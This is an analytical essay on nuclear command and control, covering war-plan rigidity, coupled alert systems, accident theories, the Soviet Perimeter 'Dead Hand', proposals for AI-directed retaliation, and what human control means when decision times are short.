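The political scientist Graham Allison published the best-known theory of these effects in a 1969 article and in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. Allison observed that most analysts explain what a state does as if one rational person had compared the alternatives and picked the best. His organisational process model instead treats the state's action as the output of large organisations following established procedures. Hundreds of people can act together reliably only if they follow a rehearsed programme instead of each doing what seems best. An organisation therefore has a small number of programmes, built for situations its members expected. Leaders can choose among these programmes and sometimes interrupt them, but they can rarely get a new one during a crisis.

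The model implies that what an organisation is doing today is the best guide to what it will do tomorrow. Allison's example was Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941 the American naval commander in Hawaii had received a war warning and reports that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes, yet the fleet did almost exactly what it had done the day before.

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, grant that Allison's ideas had an enormous influence but conclude that his models need substantial reformulation. One difficulty is that simple routines can combine into complex and adaptable behaviour, as simple instructions do in a computer program, so finding routines does not show that a government will act rigidly. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that the revised edition of Allison's book, published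 in 1999, neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the original conceptual problems. Allison's model is still useful because it directs historians to what the organisations had rehearsed before the leaders met.

### Mobilisation timetables in 1914

Strategists often compare nuclear war plans with the railway timetables by which the European powers mobilised their armies in 1914. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that the timetables helped to cause the war. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* summarises his thesis that a government that halted its mobilisation would have thrown the whole movement into disorder and lost an opportunity that might not return.

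Some episodes fit this well. On 1 August, the Kaiser wrongly concluded from a London telegram that France might stay neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, which had taken a year to plan. Wilhelm Groener, who ran the army's railway section, later insisted that his staff could have done it. Russia's generals had no workable plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. Tsar Nicholas II cancelled a general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July, but his ministers and generals persuaded him to order it again the next day.

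Many historians doubt that the timetables overwhelmed the politicians. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg points out that the continental powers gave remarkably little thought to the terms of a possible settlement, so the generals had little diplomacy to cut short. He adds that it is the danger of war that pushes states to compromise, so it is artificial to treat military moves as an intrusion on the bargaining. Dale Copeland rejects much of Trachtenberg's account but also disputes the timetable thesis. He thinks Germany preferred a continental war while Russia was still weak, in which case the exact order of the mobilisations hardly matters.

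Political leaders also overrode military convenience when a political aim mattered enough to them. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, President Poincaré kept French troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no incident could make France look like the aggressor. The haste in the plans came partly from the mistaken belief that attackers would win short, decisive wars. Van Evera (1984) describes how this belief became increasingly common in Europe, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence.

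The 1914 comparison therefore supports the claim that old plans leave leaders with few options, but gives much weaker support to the idea that plans can start a war nobody wants. The comparison still influenced leaders. In 1962 Kennedy read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, published that year, which had popularised the timetable interpretation. The National Interest's *The Great War* describes her interpretation as mistaken but of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis.

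### The single war plan

The historian David Rosenberg called the first version of the SIOP "an American Schlieffen Plan", after the German war plan of 1914. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) quotes him and describes the plan's origins. During the 1950s, SAC and the regional commanders planned their nuclear strikes separately and often aimed at the same targets. The SIOP, which the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1960, combined their forces into one coordinated attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies.

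General Lyman Lemnitzer, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the plan to Kennedy in September 1961. According to the text of his briefing, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961), the planners started with more than 80,000 potential targets, cut these to 3,729 installations and covered them with 1,060 aim points. The plan's 14 options differed mainly in how much time the forces had had to prepare, not in what kind of war the president wanted to fight.

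| Preparation time | Bombers, missiles and other delivery systems ready |
|---|---|
| None | 1,004 |
| 1 hour | 1,099 |
| 6 hours | 1,658 |
| 14 hours or more | 2,244 |

The forces that could launch at once carried 1,685 weapons, and the full force carried 3,267. Burr cites estimates by the journalist Fred Kaplan that the smaller attack would have killed 175 million Russians and Chinese and the larger one 285 million people.

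The president could choose whether to use the plan in retaliation or pre-emptively, and whether to spare the Soviet Union's European allies, apart from their air defences. In principle he could also forbid direct attacks on cities. But Lemnitzer warned that carrying out only part of the plan meant accepting "certain grave risks", because the strikes depended on each other. Early weapons were to clear corridors through the air defences for later bombers, and precise timing was to keep crews from flying into each other's explosions. Once the president had given the order, there was no effective way to rework the plan quickly for different circumstances.

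The chiefs favoured this rigidity because they expected a Soviet attack to disrupt communications so badly that only a simple response would work, and they feared that any weapons held back would not survive. They also doubted that sparing the cities would accomplish much. About 800 of the aim points were military, many of them near cities, and fallout would kill many millions even if the cities were spared. Soviet leaders might not be able to tell a limited attack from a total one. The narrow choice in 1961 was therefore largely deliberate, and inertia better explains what happened when presidents tried to widen it.

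Eisenhower said that his first report on the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but the plan went into effect. According to Burr, the commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan treated all the communist countries as a single list of targets, including any that had stayed out of the war. Kennedy's administration pressed for more flexibility and got a revision that one insider later described as "five choices for massive retaliation". The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018) reports that a Joint Staff review in June 1964 still accepted a retaliatory option meant to destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable" society.

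Later presidents had the same difficulty. The staff who wrote the SIOP worked in Nebraska, and civilians from Washington did not examine the plans closely. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, concludes that the plans developed without reference to guidance from Carter and Reagan, such as instructions to spare cities or prepare limited strikes. Pentagon civilians gained some control only in the mid-1980s and did not review the plans thoroughly until after the Cold War. Much of the record remains classified, so the planners' account may be missing. On the available evidence, though, a president could sign a directive for limited options and wrongly believe that he had them.

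### How launch under attack grew

With launch on warning, by contrast, military planners wanted the change and political leaders were the obstacle. In 1968, SAC's planners judged that firing on warning was the best military answer to a Soviet pindown attack but was politically unacceptable. They kept the idea and, according to the National Security Archive, expected the objections to fade as new warning systems arrived and the procedures for getting a presidential decision became more "streamlined". They also noted that crews would need different checklists and safety rules to launch quickly.

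Eleven years later, launch under attack was in the war plan, sooner than Brown had intended. He had adopted a recommendation to have the option ready during 1981–82 but keep it out of the war plan until it fitted properly with the other options. The published documents do not explain why it appeared early or why its targets differed so much from those Carter's targeting review had recommended.

SAC then persuaded Brown that Minuteman missiles alone could not achieve the war plan's objectives. Planners added the bombers and submarine missiles, which turned the option from a selective attack into a major one. Brown had approved the option as a stopgap, but it became one of the larger attacks a president could order, with only minutes to consider it.

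Inertia explains only part of this. SAC argued for a bigger option, and Brown had liked the idea of the capability since the early 1970s. Odom's failed attempt to have the option cancelled is weaker evidence than it appears, because his memorandum probably got no further than Brzezinski and Brown may never have seen it. A large organisation can keep a plan simply because a junior official's objection does not reach anyone who could act on it.

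### When two alert systems react to each other

Routines are harder to control when another country's routines respond to them. Bracken argued in a 1983 book that the American and Soviet warning and alert systems had become so closely coupled that they were starting to behave like a single system. For example, one side might put its bombers on alert to protect them. The other side's sensors would detect the activity within minutes. Its officers would not know what the activity meant but could not safely ignore it, so they would follow their own checklists and disperse their forces. The first side would detect this and take further precautions. Nobody would have decided to escalate, and the people taking each step would see it as defensive.

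The steps a country takes to protect its forces look more threatening to its adversary. Readying bombers to escape an attack, for example, looks much like readying them to begin one. According to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, both superpowers thought they needed the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each feared the other's strategy.

A simple model, which is not Bracken's own, shows when such a process would stop. Suppose that country A answers each step of country B's alert with *a* steps of its own, and B answers each of A's steps with *b*. If A begins by moving up one step, then

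total rise in A's alert = 1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1/(1 − *ab*), provided *ab* is less than 1

If each side answers a step with half a step, *ab* is 0.25 and A rises by 1.33 steps in total. If each answers with nine-tenths of a step, A rises by about 5.3 steps. If they match each other fully, the sum has no limit, so both sides climb to their highest alert. Either side can end the process by not reacting, because *ab* is then zero.

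The alerts of 1962 and 1973 ended in roughly that way. On 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, SAC went to DEFCON 2, one level below readiness for imminent war. Its commander, General Thomas Power, announced this to his forces over an unencrypted radio channel. The Soviet government had already declared higher readiness for its armed forces. American intelligence noticed preparations in some units but did not see a comparable alert of Soviet long-range nuclear forces. Those forces were small and vulnerable, and preparing them visibly might have invited an American attack.

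In October 1973, Brezhnev warned Nixon that the Soviet Union might act alone to enforce a ceasefire between Egypt and Israel. Nixon's senior advisers, meeting at night without him, put American forces worldwide on DEFCON 3. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended Politburo meetings, recalled in *Inside the Kremlin during the Yom Kippur War* (1995) that the alert surprised the Soviet leaders. Some proposed military measures in return, but Brezhnev decided not to respond. The fleets in the Mediterranean came closer to fitting Bracken's pattern. American and Soviet ships were already following each other at close range, and after the alert Soviet ships began practising attacks on American carriers.

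Neither crisis produced the spiral that Bracken feared, and Soviet leaders held back both times. But he worried most about a crisis in which both sides had already put their main forces on high alert, and that did not happen in either year. In 1962, the United States did not have working infrared warning satellites. The two cases show that leaders can stop the escalation early, while their own forces are still on fairly low alert, but not whether they could do so later.

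Missiles that are always ready to launch do not have to go on alert in a crisis, so there is less for the other side to see. According to the National Security Archive, Carter received intelligence that up to 70 per cent of the Soviet ICBM force could be ready to launch from its normal posture in about three minutes. Such readiness reduces the danger Bracken described, but it keeps the missiles minutes from launch every day. Bombers, submarines leaving port and leaders moving to bunkers would still give the other side something to react to.

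### Normal accidents and high reliability

An alert can also go wrong inside one country. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents even if competent people run them. In his account, these technologies are both interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways that neither designers nor operators expect, and tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, since every device adds new connections that can fail.

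Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley were more hopeful than Perrow. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which handled dangerous technology with remarkably few disasters. In high reliability theory, which grew out of this work, safety comes from leaders who put it first, backup systems, staff trained to act on the spot, and constant learning from errors and exercises. A well-run nuclear command can be extremely safe if this theory is right, but if Perrow is right, good management can delay a catastrophe without ruling it out.

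Sagan tested these ideas against each other in *The Limits of Safety*. In the archives, he found a long series of close calls involving American nuclear forces, even though their money, strict discipline and record of no accidental nuclear war should have made them an easy case for high reliability theory. At Duluth, Minnesota, on the night of 25 October 1962, a guard shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong bell, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

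The next day, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched an ICBM on a test flight across the Pacific. They had scheduled it before the crisis, and nobody in authority had thought to cancel it, although other missiles at the base now carried nuclear warheads. On 27 October, an American U-2 on a routine air-sampling flight strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to bring it home. Because of the alert, the American fighters were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles. Kennedy had chosen a blockade to avoid a sudden clash. He had not ordered any of this, and his advisers had not discussed it.

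Sagan describes a safety measure that could have made an accident look like a Soviet attack. SAC kept a bomber flying near Thule, Greenland, so that if communications failed, its crew could report whether the warning radar there had survived. This arrangement had helped to end the false alarm of November 1961. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If one had occurred near the radar, SAC would have lost contact with both the base and the bomber and received a report of a nuclear detonation, which would have seemed to confirm an attack.

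Sagan concluded that normal accidents theory explained this history better, though he accepted that both good design and luck had helped. He also found that the organisations often learned badly, because officers had reasons to hide mistakes or describe a narrow escape as proof that the system worked.

La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man, because the Berkeley researchers had described how a few unusual organisations operated and had never promised that others could avoid accidents by copying them. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, objected in 1999 that complexity and coupling were too vague to measure and that Perrow's theory applied to very few accidents. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues argued in 2009 that high reliability researchers confused reliability with safety, since every component can work as specified and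 still contribute to a disaster.

Close calls can't settle the dispute by themselves. The people who stopped the pilots at Volk Field were part of the system, so a supporter of high reliability theory can count that night as a success. Perrow's prediction is just as hard to refute, since an accident that has not happened may still happen. It is easier to check whether the organisations learned, and their record is mixed. SAC ended its routine flights of nuclear-armed bombers after the Thule crash, but it had already lost four hydrogen bombs over Spain in a mid-air collision two years earlier. In 1980, test data again appeared as real warning, less than four months after Brown had assured Carter that it could not. Sagan seems right that these organisations learned poorly, even if his evidence can't show how close any of the incidents came to war.

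### The case for routine

Improvisation can be more dangerous than following a rigid procedure. In October 1962, SAC hurried its first Minuteman missiles into service at Malmstrom during the crisis, before the normal arrangements were complete. The Secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that special safety conditions meant the missiles would take hours to launch, but the National Security Archive says crews could have launched them immediately. Sagan found that SAC and its contractors appeared to have "improvised their own safety procedures" and seriously compromised the missiles' safety.

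Procedure can also restrain a leader. In *Peril* (2021), the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report that Milley, worried about President Trump's state of mind in January 2021, went through the launch procedure with senior officers at the Pentagon and told them that he had to be part of it. Milley was not in the chain of command, so he could not block an order, but insisting on the usual steps would have given other people time to question it. This protection is limited because the procedure exists to carry out any valid presidential order quickly, including a rash one.

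A short list of options may itself discourage a president from using nuclear weapons. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Carl Kaysen of Kennedy's national security staff thought the SIOP far too blunt and sketched a much smaller surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces by a few dozen bombers. Kennedy did not adopt it, but he might have been more tempted if the attack had been ready and rehearsed, with lower casualty estimates. Supporters of limited options reply that a president whose only choices are surrender and a massacre may make a threat that nobody believes, and would have no way to keep a war small if one began. They have a good point about what happens after deterrence fails. But presidents would be wise to worry about which limited options their staff make easiest to choose, especially those that work only if someone fires within minutes.

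### The alert posture after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States lost the opponent for which it had designed its rapid launch procedures. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that American bombers would come off the alert they had kept for more than thirty years, along with the 450 Minuteman II missiles that were due for retirement. Crews began to stand down within days, which showed how fast alert levels could change. The remaining Minuteman missiles stayed ready to launch.

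His successors criticised that readiness but kept it. As a candidate, George W. Bush said that having so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch". In his 2013 guidance on nuclear employment, Obama acknowledged that a disarming surprise attack had become much less likely. He directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack, but also to retain the ability. The National Security Archive suggests that both presidents wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Pentagon, which is plausible but still a guess.

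Officials argued that the missiles should stay on alert because returning them to alert during a crisis could alarm an opponent. This is Bracken's coupling problem used as a defence of constant readiness. The argument is serious, so the posture's survival does not prove inertia. Still, officials came to rely on it more after the original argument, the danger of a massive surprise attack, had weakened. A president who takes missiles off alert is also personally responsible if something then goes wrong, while one who leaves them on alert seems to have made no decision.

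An American government starting from nothing in 1995 would probably not have put hundreds of missiles in fixed silos and kept them minutes from launch. That posture lasted through the 1990s partly because nobody had to choose it again. American planners may have new reasons to choose it in 2026, because China has loaded new silos of its own and appears to be moving towards launch on warning.

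## Automatic retaliation

A government that fears decapitation can build a machine to help it retaliate. Such machines differ in how much they automate. The simplest relays an order that a leader has already given. A more automated one transfers authority to a surviving officer when certain conditions hold, and that officer decides whether to fire. A fully automatic one launches the missiles by itself.

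Relays are fairly uncontroversial. From the 1960s until 1991, the United States kept a few Minuteman missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. If other links had failed, crews could have recorded a launch order in these missiles and fired them, and the transmitters would have broadcast the order to bombers, silos and submarines from high above the Earth. Someone with the authority to order a launch would still have had to do so. Whether a person or a machine decides to retaliate once the leaders are dead is a harder question, and much popular writing about Perimeter, the Soviet system nicknamed "Dead Hand", doesn't address it.

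### How Perimeter works

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the procedure that Perimeter belonged to. In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call that probably included the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would use their briefcases to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch anything itself.

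The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the leaders were still alive, they could order retaliation or decide against it. Podvig says they might have treated a single explosion as an accident.

Perimeter was designed to allow retaliation if the Soviet leaders were dead. The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch, but only after it had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Special command missiles would then take off and transmit the order directly to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between. Engineers began work on these missiles in 1974 and flight-tested them from 1979, and the system entered service in January 1985.

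Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who helped develop the system, described its logic to *Wired* magazine in 2009. A senior official would switch it on in a crisis. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors would then monitor for signs of a nuclear explosion. If they detected any, the system would check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down, since someone who could order a counterattack was presumably alive. If the links had failed, it would immediately transfer launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

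On this account, Perimeter uses its sensors and bunker to transfer the authority to decide on a launch, and its command missiles to relay the decision to the silos.

### Was there a person in the bunker?

Blair brought the system to wide attention in the West in 1993. According to the *New York Times* report of his account, officials would switch on the dead hand in a crisis. If sensors then detected an attack on Moscow and the links to the top commanders broke, the system would signal the rockets to broadcast the attack orders. By 2007 Blair was calling the arrangement "semi-automatic", although his earlier account seems to describe an automatic launch.

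The journalist David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground would have to decide whether to launch the command rockets. According to Hoffman, Soviet designers had drawn up a fully automatic version of the system and concluded that it was crazy.

Former Soviet officials interviewed by an American defence contractor in the early 1990s disagreed about whether the system could launch missiles automatically. Varfolomey Korobushin, once a deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that it would launch all the missiles automatically. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed an automatic trigger but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's own advice. Korobushin may have been describing a design rather than the system the Soviet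 Union built.

Podvig's account is the most cautious and draws on Soviet documents, which suggest that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that leaders would activate in a "threatening period" after notifying the enemy. The idea did not win enough support among leaders, and the system never operated in that mode. Podvig adds that no outsider knows how much freedom the operators of the reserve post had.

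The evidence therefore favours the account of Yarynich, Hoffman and Podvig over Blair's first one, and a person probably had to act before anything was launched. The evidence is much weaker on how much discretion that person had. The officers may have had the right to judge the situation and refuse, or they may have had orders to launch as soon as the conditions were met, in which case they would have added little except a short delay.

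Perimeter apparently still exists. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was operational. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that it was working and had been improved, though he worried that new American intermediate-range missiles could make it ineffective. In the summer of 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump, who announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines in response. Russian officials have an interest in saying the system works, and none of these statements shows whether it has become more automatic since the 1980s. Podvig thinks the basic command procedures have probably stayed the same.

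### The doomsday machine and the value of having no choice

Fully automatic retaliation began as a thought experiment. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined a device buried deep underground that could destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn called it a doomsday machine and compared it with what planners wanted from a deterrent. It was frightening, persuasive and almost impossible to stop, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and one error would kill everyone. He also used it to ask how far people already accepted the same faults in ordinary nuclear arsenals.

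Such a machine is attractive because an enemy may doubt a threat to retaliate. Once an attack has destroyed a country, its surviving leaders gain nothing by killing millions of people on the other side. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a person can strengthen a threat by giving up the ability to back out of it. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

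A simple calculation shows when this would matter. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if there is no retaliation and loses *L* if there is, and that the chance of retaliation is *p*. The attack is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If the loss is 99 times the gain, a chance of retaliation above 1 per cent is enough to deter an attack. A machine that raised *p* from 90 to 100 per cent would then add no deterrence. The machine would help only if the attacker believed that killing the leaders could bring *p* close to zero, which is the situation the Soviet Union feared.

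An automatic system could also start a nuclear war by mistake. If the chance of a deliberate attack is one in 1,000 a year, a system that prevented every such attack would still make nuclear war more likely if it fired by mistake more than once in 1,000 years. According to Podvig, the designers of the Soviet command system set a far stricter standard, that an unauthorised launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but no test could have shown that they had met it.

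The argument for automatic retaliation also assumes that the enemy knows about the machine. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built one but has not yet announced it when a rogue American general orders his bombers to attack. The real Soviet Union did not tell the United States the basic principles of its command procedures, and most of the world first heard of Perimeter two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. American intelligence may have known more, but a secret system does little to make a threat believable.

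The machine must also not fire by mistake. Perimeter was much better in this respect than launch on warning, because it waited for explosions. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and Petrov's in 1983 would not have met its conditions, since nothing had exploded. But a nuclear accident at the same time as a communications failure might have met them, and SAC had experienced the two separately, with the failed lines of 1961 and the Thule crash of 1968. A RAND study lists a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand as one of three main ways in which an inadvertent nuclear war could start. Leaving the system off in calm times reduces the risk, but it would be on in a crisis, when other things are most likely to go wrong.

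Finally, the machine must be hard to deceive. Sensors can establish that a bomb has exploded in Moscow but not who put it there, so a third country or a terrorist group could in principle start a war between two others. If Yarynich described the logic correctly, an enemy might also prevent retaliation by destroying the General Staff but keeping a false signal running on its line, so that the equipment shuts down.

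An officer in the bunker would help with all these problems except secrecy. The officer can listen to foreign radio stations, remember what the crisis was about, and question why only one bomb has gone off. But an officer who can refuse to fire weakens the commitment to retaliate that Schelling's reasoning supports. If Podvig is right, Soviet leaders considered this trade-off and preferred the weaker commitment.

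### Time to wait

Perimeter makes more sense as a way to reassure the Soviet leaders. Yarynich thought it protected against hasty decisions, because a leader who received a warning could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and no launch. If it was true and the leaders died, the officers in the bunker could still retaliate. The leader no longer had to choose between firing on an uncertain report and possibly never firing at all. This benefit didn't depend on the Americans knowing about the system, which may help explain why Moscow thought it was worth having even while keeping it secret.

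The preliminary command fits this interpretation. Podvig says the threshold for giving it was "not prohibitively high" because it was not a launch order. That made waiting easier, but it also meant leaders might activate the system on a false alarm, leaving the sensors and duty officers as the remaining safeguards.

How much pressure Perimeter relieved depends on Soviet strategy. If launch on warning was as central as Blair believed, Perimeter gave leaders an alternative they badly needed. Podvig holds that they already planned to retaliate after an attack, partly because their radars stood on Soviet territory and would have detected incoming missiles too late to launch on warning. Retaliation also required few surviving launchers. One Soviet document estimated that about 15 per cent of the mobile missile launchers would survive and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States.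 If Podvig is right, Perimeter made an existing policy of waiting more dependable.

No Soviet leader ever had to show that he would wait rather than launch early, and Perimeter has not led Russia to renounce an early launch. Russia's published doctrine of 2020 lists "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack as grounds for using nuclear weapons, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that these passages may be meant mainly to leave an attacker uncertain.

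### The proposal for an American system

In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an automated system too (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019). Russia was developing hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and they feared that what they called attack-time compression might soon leave a president with six minutes at most to decide.

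"America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" considers four ways for the United States to respond to shorter warning of a nuclear attack. The country could invest in forces that would survive a first strike, for example by putting its ICBMs on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. It could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that they would be equally short of time and more willing to negotiate. The fourth option is a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, select the appropriate response and direct the forces to carry it out.

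The proposal was more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that artificial intelligence was "no panacea" and that a system could not learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program learns the board game Go. They cared less about which option the government chose than about the shrinking time for a decision. Still, *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarised the idea as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button.

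Lowther and McGiffin said openly that their system would go further than Perimeter, because it would choose a response from its own assessment of the incoming attack. It would also lose Perimeter's best safeguard, which is waiting for explosions. A system built to beat a six-minute deadline cannot wait that long, so it would be an automatic form of launch on warning. The machine would determine whether an attack was real. A supporter could argue that a person had still made the decision, since the president had approved every response beforehand, but that approval would settle only how to respond to a real attack.

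O'Brien replied a few weeks later in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that the new weapons had not changed the situation much. Russia's Avangard glider is slower than an ordinary ICBM over a long flight, so it would give the president more time, although it is harder to predict where it will land. A nuclear torpedo cannot reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines do threaten Washington, but have done for decades, and American missile submarines are always at sea.

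O'Brien also doubted that the machine would work, because an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and attack the networks that carried the real data, whereas in Go both players can see every piece. He did want computers to help analysts sort intelligence. In 1962, the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963. In case the president was dead or unreachable, he preferred mobile command posts, spare communications and an Air Force One that could refuel in flight.

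His case is strong as long as the submarines are safe. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026) that he was "profoundly worried" that better detection would expose them. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, did not think this would happen soon. Despite his worry, McGuire rejects automation because it would add a substantial risk to a system that already has backups in case of a decapitation strike.

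McGuire thinks Russia has more reason to automate because its leaders "don't trust their people to use the weapon". Such distrust may explain why Soviet officials considered an automatic mode, but it doesn't explain well the system Hoffman and Podvig describe, in which retaliation depended on a few duty officers in a bunker.

### Does an automated threat work better?

Most of this debate is about deterring an attack on one's own country. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, asked whether threatening automatic retaliation could also help an aggressor. They used survey experiments because no aggressor is known to have made such a threat.

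The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the weapons. In the other, he announces that Russian artificial intelligence systems will launch them automatically if they detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed that the orders are real.

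The researchers surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023 and about 1,060 more in February 2024, randomly assigning each person one version to read. The second survey dropped a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In October 2024, they surveyed 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Because this group was so small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

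| Effect of automating the threat | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change, about 39% either way |
| Willingness to back down | Up | No significant change | Up about 9 points |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

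*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the same researchers' summary for War on the Rocks, puts the effect on the public's belief in the threat at over 13 points. The main text of the paper gives 12.3 points for that effect in the first survey and over 13 for the fear of an accident. The small difference may be because the summary uses an estimate from the second survey.

The MPs' answers are harder to explain. According to the theory, automation makes people back down by making a threat more believable. The MPs were more willing to back down but did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, since nobody can bargain with it, and so chose to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make a retreat easier to explain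 to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results.

Only the first public survey found both effects that the theory predicts. If automation made no difference, a shift at least as large as the MPs' 9 points would arise by chance about one time in fifty. This is decent evidence from 117 people, but not conclusive. MPs who read both versions could also see what the researchers had changed, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite studies that found this design reliable. In the first public survey, 42 to 47 per cent of people still supported using force under either threat.

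The scenario also removed the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing the enemy that the system is on. Respondents learned this from their own intelligence agencies. A real government would have to persuade its enemy without revealing the computer code, since that could expose a weakness, and the enemy would know that the government had every reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a modest chance that the claim is true might frighten people. They advise NATO countries against building such a system, because the risk of malfunction or hacking is too great.

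### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain prepares for decapitation with handwritten letters instead of an automatic system. Each new prime minister writes identical letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, and each submarine carries its letter in a safe. A commander opens it only if an attack has destroyed the British government and killed both the prime minister and their chosen deputy for a nuclear emergency. The historian Peter Hennessy, who describes these arrangements in *The Secret State* (2002), reports that the commander's checks include whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The prime minister can reportedly order the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement or to put the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

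Like Perimeter, the British arrangement requires signs of an attack and the loss of the leadership, but in Britain a person checks for them. The letter is a kind of predelegation, but it can also tell the commander to do nothing, an option that would defeat the purpose of a doomsday machine. It is a weak commitment because no enemy knows what it contains and a commander might disobey it. By the earlier calculation, this weakness may not matter much, because an attacker who thinks there is even a modest chance that the letter orders retaliation has good reason not to attack.

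O'Brien suggested in passing that American submarines could also carry such letters. They suit a submarine because its commander has the missiles on board and can spend days listening for signs that the government has survived. A Soviet duty officer would have had to get orders to silos scattered across a country under nuclear attack, which is why Perimeter needed its command missiles.

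## What human control amounts to in minutes or seconds

A British submarine commander who listens for Radio 4 before opening the prime minister's letter of last resort may have days to think. A president warned of incoming missiles has minutes, and the crew of an air-defence battery may have seconds. A person approves the launch in all three cases, so a government could truthfully say that each is under human control.

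Analysts usually classify human control by the person's place in the sequence. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until someone approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless someone stops it. A human out of the loop cannot intervene, or cannot do so in time. These labels don't cover how much the person can find out before acting, so an operator with two seconds to stop a missile is classed as on the loop despite being effectively out of it.

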